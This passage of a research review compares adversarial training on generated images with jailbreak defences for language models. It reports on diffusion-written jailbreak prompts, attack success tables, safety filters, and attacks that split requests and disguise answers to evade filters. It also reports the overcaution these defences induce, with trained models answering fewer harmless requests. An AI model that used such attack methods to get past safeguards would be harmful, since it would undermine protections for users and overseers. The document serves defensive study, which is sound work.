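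Other papers cite the image literature without clearly building on it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists Wang's paper alongside work on jailbreaks, and *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) lists DeepMind's paper of October 2021. *Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2024) trains models on generated safe answers. It describes adversarial training as one of the best defences for image classifiers and says its use on language models is still being researched.

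In Anthropic's 2025 paper on filters, Sharma and colleagues cite none of the four main image papers. They instead credit Markov and colleagues (2023), who used generated text to train content filters, and Perez and colleagues (2022), who used one language model to attack another.

Some researchers worked in both fields. Vikash Sehwag, first author of the Princeton image paper, co-wrote *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark and leaderboard for jailbreaks. So did Francesco Croce and Maksym Andriushchenko, the first two authors of RobustBench, which *JailbreakBench* cites as the equivalent for images. Prateek Mittal, last author of the Princeton paper, was also last author of *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). These projects brought attacks and benchmarking from images to language models,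 but they do not show that anyone did the same with generated training data.

### A diffusion model that writes jailbreaks

A model that refuses a dangerous request may answer it when someone translates it or puts it in the past tense. Hu's team blamed this common failure on training sets that cover too few of the ways people can phrase a request.

To write more of them, the team used LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. Most language models write an answer to a given prompt. LLaDA can also work backwards, filling in a prompt that would lead to a given harmful answer. The team generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, tried them on the model it wanted to protect, and kept the 16 per behaviour that worked best. It then trained the model on

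min over θ of E [ max over δ of ( log p(y | x + δ; θ) − log p(r | x + δ; θ) ) ] + λ · KL

where x is a generated prompt, y the harmful answer and r a refusal. The perturbation δ changes the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model. The last term penalises changes in the model's answers to ordinary requests. The structure is close to that of DeepMind's image formula, in which a generator supplies the inputs and an attacker perturbs them during training.

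The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded against Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The last column is the score on XSTest, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Training | Computer-optimised text | Rewriting by another model | Random scrambling | Prompts from a diffusion model | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
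|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Adversarial training only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Both | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The combination works far better than either part alone, as it does for images.

However, almost all of the improvement over plain adversarial training is against the diffusion prompts, which are written with the same technique as the training prompts. "Any attack" also includes a fifth attack, which repeats the plain request many times. The failure rates for the four attacks other than diffusion prompts add up to 18% for the combined method and 17% for plain adversarial training, so those are the most requests each method could fail on across the four. The evidence that generated prompts protect Llama 3 against other kinds of attack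 is therefore weak.

The results for Qwen2.5, with 14 billion parameters, are better. The same sum is 8% with generated prompts and 34% without. But the run with generated prompts also used twice as many attack steps in training, so the prompts may not account for all of the difference.

### Coverage, realism and better generators

DeepMind's theory says that a network with enough capacity can learn from unrealistic images as long as the training set covers every kind of realistic one. Language models seem to benefit from coverage too. When Hu's team increased the number of different prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of diffusion-written attacks fell from 54% to 22%. (The table's 32% comes from a model that answered somewhat more harmless requests.)

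The quality of the prompts mattered at least as much. A model trained on the 16 best prompts per behaviour resisted 78% of the attacks, compared with 39% for one trained on the 16 worst. Even a single good prompt per behaviour gave 46%. "Good" here means that the prompt succeeded as an attack, not that it reads like something a person would write. A string of scrambled letters, for example, can be an effective jailbreak. For text, then, the lesson from images is that training examples can look unnatural but need to work as attacks. No language study has varied coverage and model size together, so the part of the theory about capacity remains untested.

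The experiment also bears on whether a better generator helps more than extra samples. For images, a million samples from EDM helped a WRN-28-10 about as much as 100 million from the older DDPM. For text, one effective prompt helped more than 16 ineffective ones, but all of them came from the same generator. Peng and colleagues did compare generators, and found that the number of examples mattered more than the strength of the model that generated them. LLaDA is no larger than either model that Hu's team protected. Careful selection seems able to make up for a modest text generator, whereas selecting individual images added little in the image experiments.

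### Imperfect labels

DeepMind's experiment with a deliberately bad labeller showed that wrong labels do only moderate harm for images. Nobody has run an equally direct test on a language-model filter. The closest evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who trained one version of their probe on yes-or-no labels from the process that generated the text, and another on probabilities from a filter based on Claude Sonnet 4. The two versions performed about equally well. This suggests that a classifier's labels are good enough, although that classifier had probably learned from much the same generated data.

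The type of error probably matters more for text than for images. An image labeller's mistakes are spread over ten classes and partly cancel out, but a text filter has only one boundary to learn, and the mistakes collect around it. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend keeping generated harmless examples clear of the boundary and checking that every generated attack gets a harmful answer from an unguarded model.

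### When more data stops helping

For images, extra data soon stops helping unless the network is larger and trains for longer. Anthropic's filters fit this pattern, since extra data helped the fine-tuned filters more than the small probe, which has much less capacity. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe attached to a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate filter needs 8 billion.

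Sharma and colleagues also trained filters of five sizes on the same amount of data, and the larger ones were consistently more robust. Among filters that check requests, the larger ones also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. But neither study varied size, data and training length together, as Bartoldson and colleagues did for images, so developers have no formula for deciding which of the three to increase.

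### The effect on ordinary use

Training on generated images raised classifiers' clean accuracy as well as their robust accuracy. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to keep its general abilities without refusing more harmless requests.

Language models mostly keep their general abilities after this kind of training. In Hu's experiments, Llama 3's score on MMLU, the set of exam questions, went from 63.8% to 63.9%, while Qwen2.5's fell from 78.9% to 77.3%. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on varied generated attacks made it much more robust without hurting its capabilities.

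The share of harmless requests that the models answered fell more, from 66.0% to 46.4% for Llama 3 and from 74.8% to 46.4% for Qwen2.5. Adversarial training without generated prompts caused the same drop for Llama 3, so adding the generated prompts did not lower the share further. For Qwen2.5, adding them coincided with a further drop, from 54.4% to 46.4%.

This lesson carries over only in part. Training on generated images of frogs helps a classifier both recognise frogs and resist attacks, but training on generated jailbreaks only makes a language model refuse. Developers also have to generate harmless examples, and the studies that did so, such as Anthropic's and WildTeaming, had far fewer wrong refusals.

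### Where the analogy breaks down

An image attacker has to stay within ε of a photograph. Chao and colleagues define a jailbreak as any prompt P for which

Judge( LLM(P), G ) = True

where G is the harmful goal and P can be any sequence of tokens of any length. Hu's team has a perturbation in its formula, but set its limit so high that only the number of attack steps restrains it. Without an agreed limit, robust accuracy has no fixed meaning, and results depend on which attacks the testers try. JailbreakBench standardises how to test defences but not the attacks themselves, because a fair test has to adapt the attack to the defence. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) still warns that choices made in the evaluation can be hard to separate from real differences in robustness.

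Attackers can also deliberately write prompts unlike anything in the training data, as they did against Anthropic's older filters by splitting up requests and disguising answers. But these attacks can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 using hard science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. This loss works a little like a perturbation limit, since an attack that changes too much ruins the answer. However, the loss varies widely between attacks, and attackers can look for ones that reduce accuracy less.

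A safety filter's labels depend on a policy. A picture of a cat shows a cat under any policy, but Anthropic's chemical-weapons filter has to treat a request for help with a phishing scam as harmless. Sharma and colleagues found that filters worked better when they started from a model with no safety training. They suspect that a safety-trained model already had a broader notion of harm, which conflicted with the policy. But because the policy is written down, developers can change it and generate new labels.

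Policy labels also make the results harder to measure. Chao and colleagues had three experts judge 200 attempted jailbreaks, and the experts agreed about 95% of the time. On those examples and 100 harmless ones, the best automated judge matched the experts' majority view 90.7% of the time, and a simple rule-based judge matched it 56% of the time. These error rates can be larger than the differences between good defences.

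Unlike the image generators used for CIFAR-10, a language generator usually contains information that isn't in the training set, because it was trained on enormous amounts of other text. Developers often use a generator stronger than the model they are training. LLaDA isn't larger than the models it helped to protect, but it was also pretrained separately. The closest image result is on TinyImageNet, where most of the gain came from outside data.

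Finally, text has no transfer theorem that anyone can put numbers into. Hu and colleagues prove that if the loss always lies between −M and M, then

| R_real − R_generated | ≤ 2Mε

where R is the average adversarial loss on real or generated prompts. Here ε is the average total variation distance between the real and generated prompts for each harmful answer. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of prompts, so it runs from 0 to 1. The team assumes that ε is small but doesn't measure it, which would require knowing how people really phrase such requests.

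Princeton's distance is also hard to calculate, but unlike total variation, it accounts for how similar two images are. If no generated image exactly matched a photograph but each was only one brightness step away from one, the Princeton distance could be tiny while the total variation was 1. The bound would then be 2M, which holds for any two distributions. Hu and colleagues also present the improvement from 1 to 16 prompts as evidence for the theorem, but drawing more prompts doesn't bring the generator closer to the real distribution. The theorem also covers prompts that people are likely to write, while a determined attacker looks for unlikely ones.

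### Forerunner or separate success?

The image work can be seen as a forerunner because the method was similar. In both fields, a defence overfitted to a small training set, and researchers enlarged the set with a generator instead of collecting more data by hand. Varied data helped, small models soon stopped benefiting from more of it, and generated data worked best when combined with adversarial training. Hu and colleagues made the connection explicitly, and several researchers moved from one field to the other.

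But language researchers also had their own precedents. *ASSERT* (2023), a method for testing language models with generated prompts, traces generated adversarial data to Bartolo and colleagues (2021), who used it for question-answering systems, and to Perez and colleagues. Bartolo's paper appeared in the same year as the Princeton and DeepMind results. Developers also had practical reasons to generate text, regardless of the image results, because real jailbreaks are scarce and attackers keep changing them.

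There is a stronger case that the filters and refusal training now in use succeeded independently of the image work, because their documented sources are in language research and the models that generate their training data add outside knowledge. Hu's method more plausibly descends from the image work, but it comes from a single 2026 study, and its clearest gains are against the kind of attack used in training.
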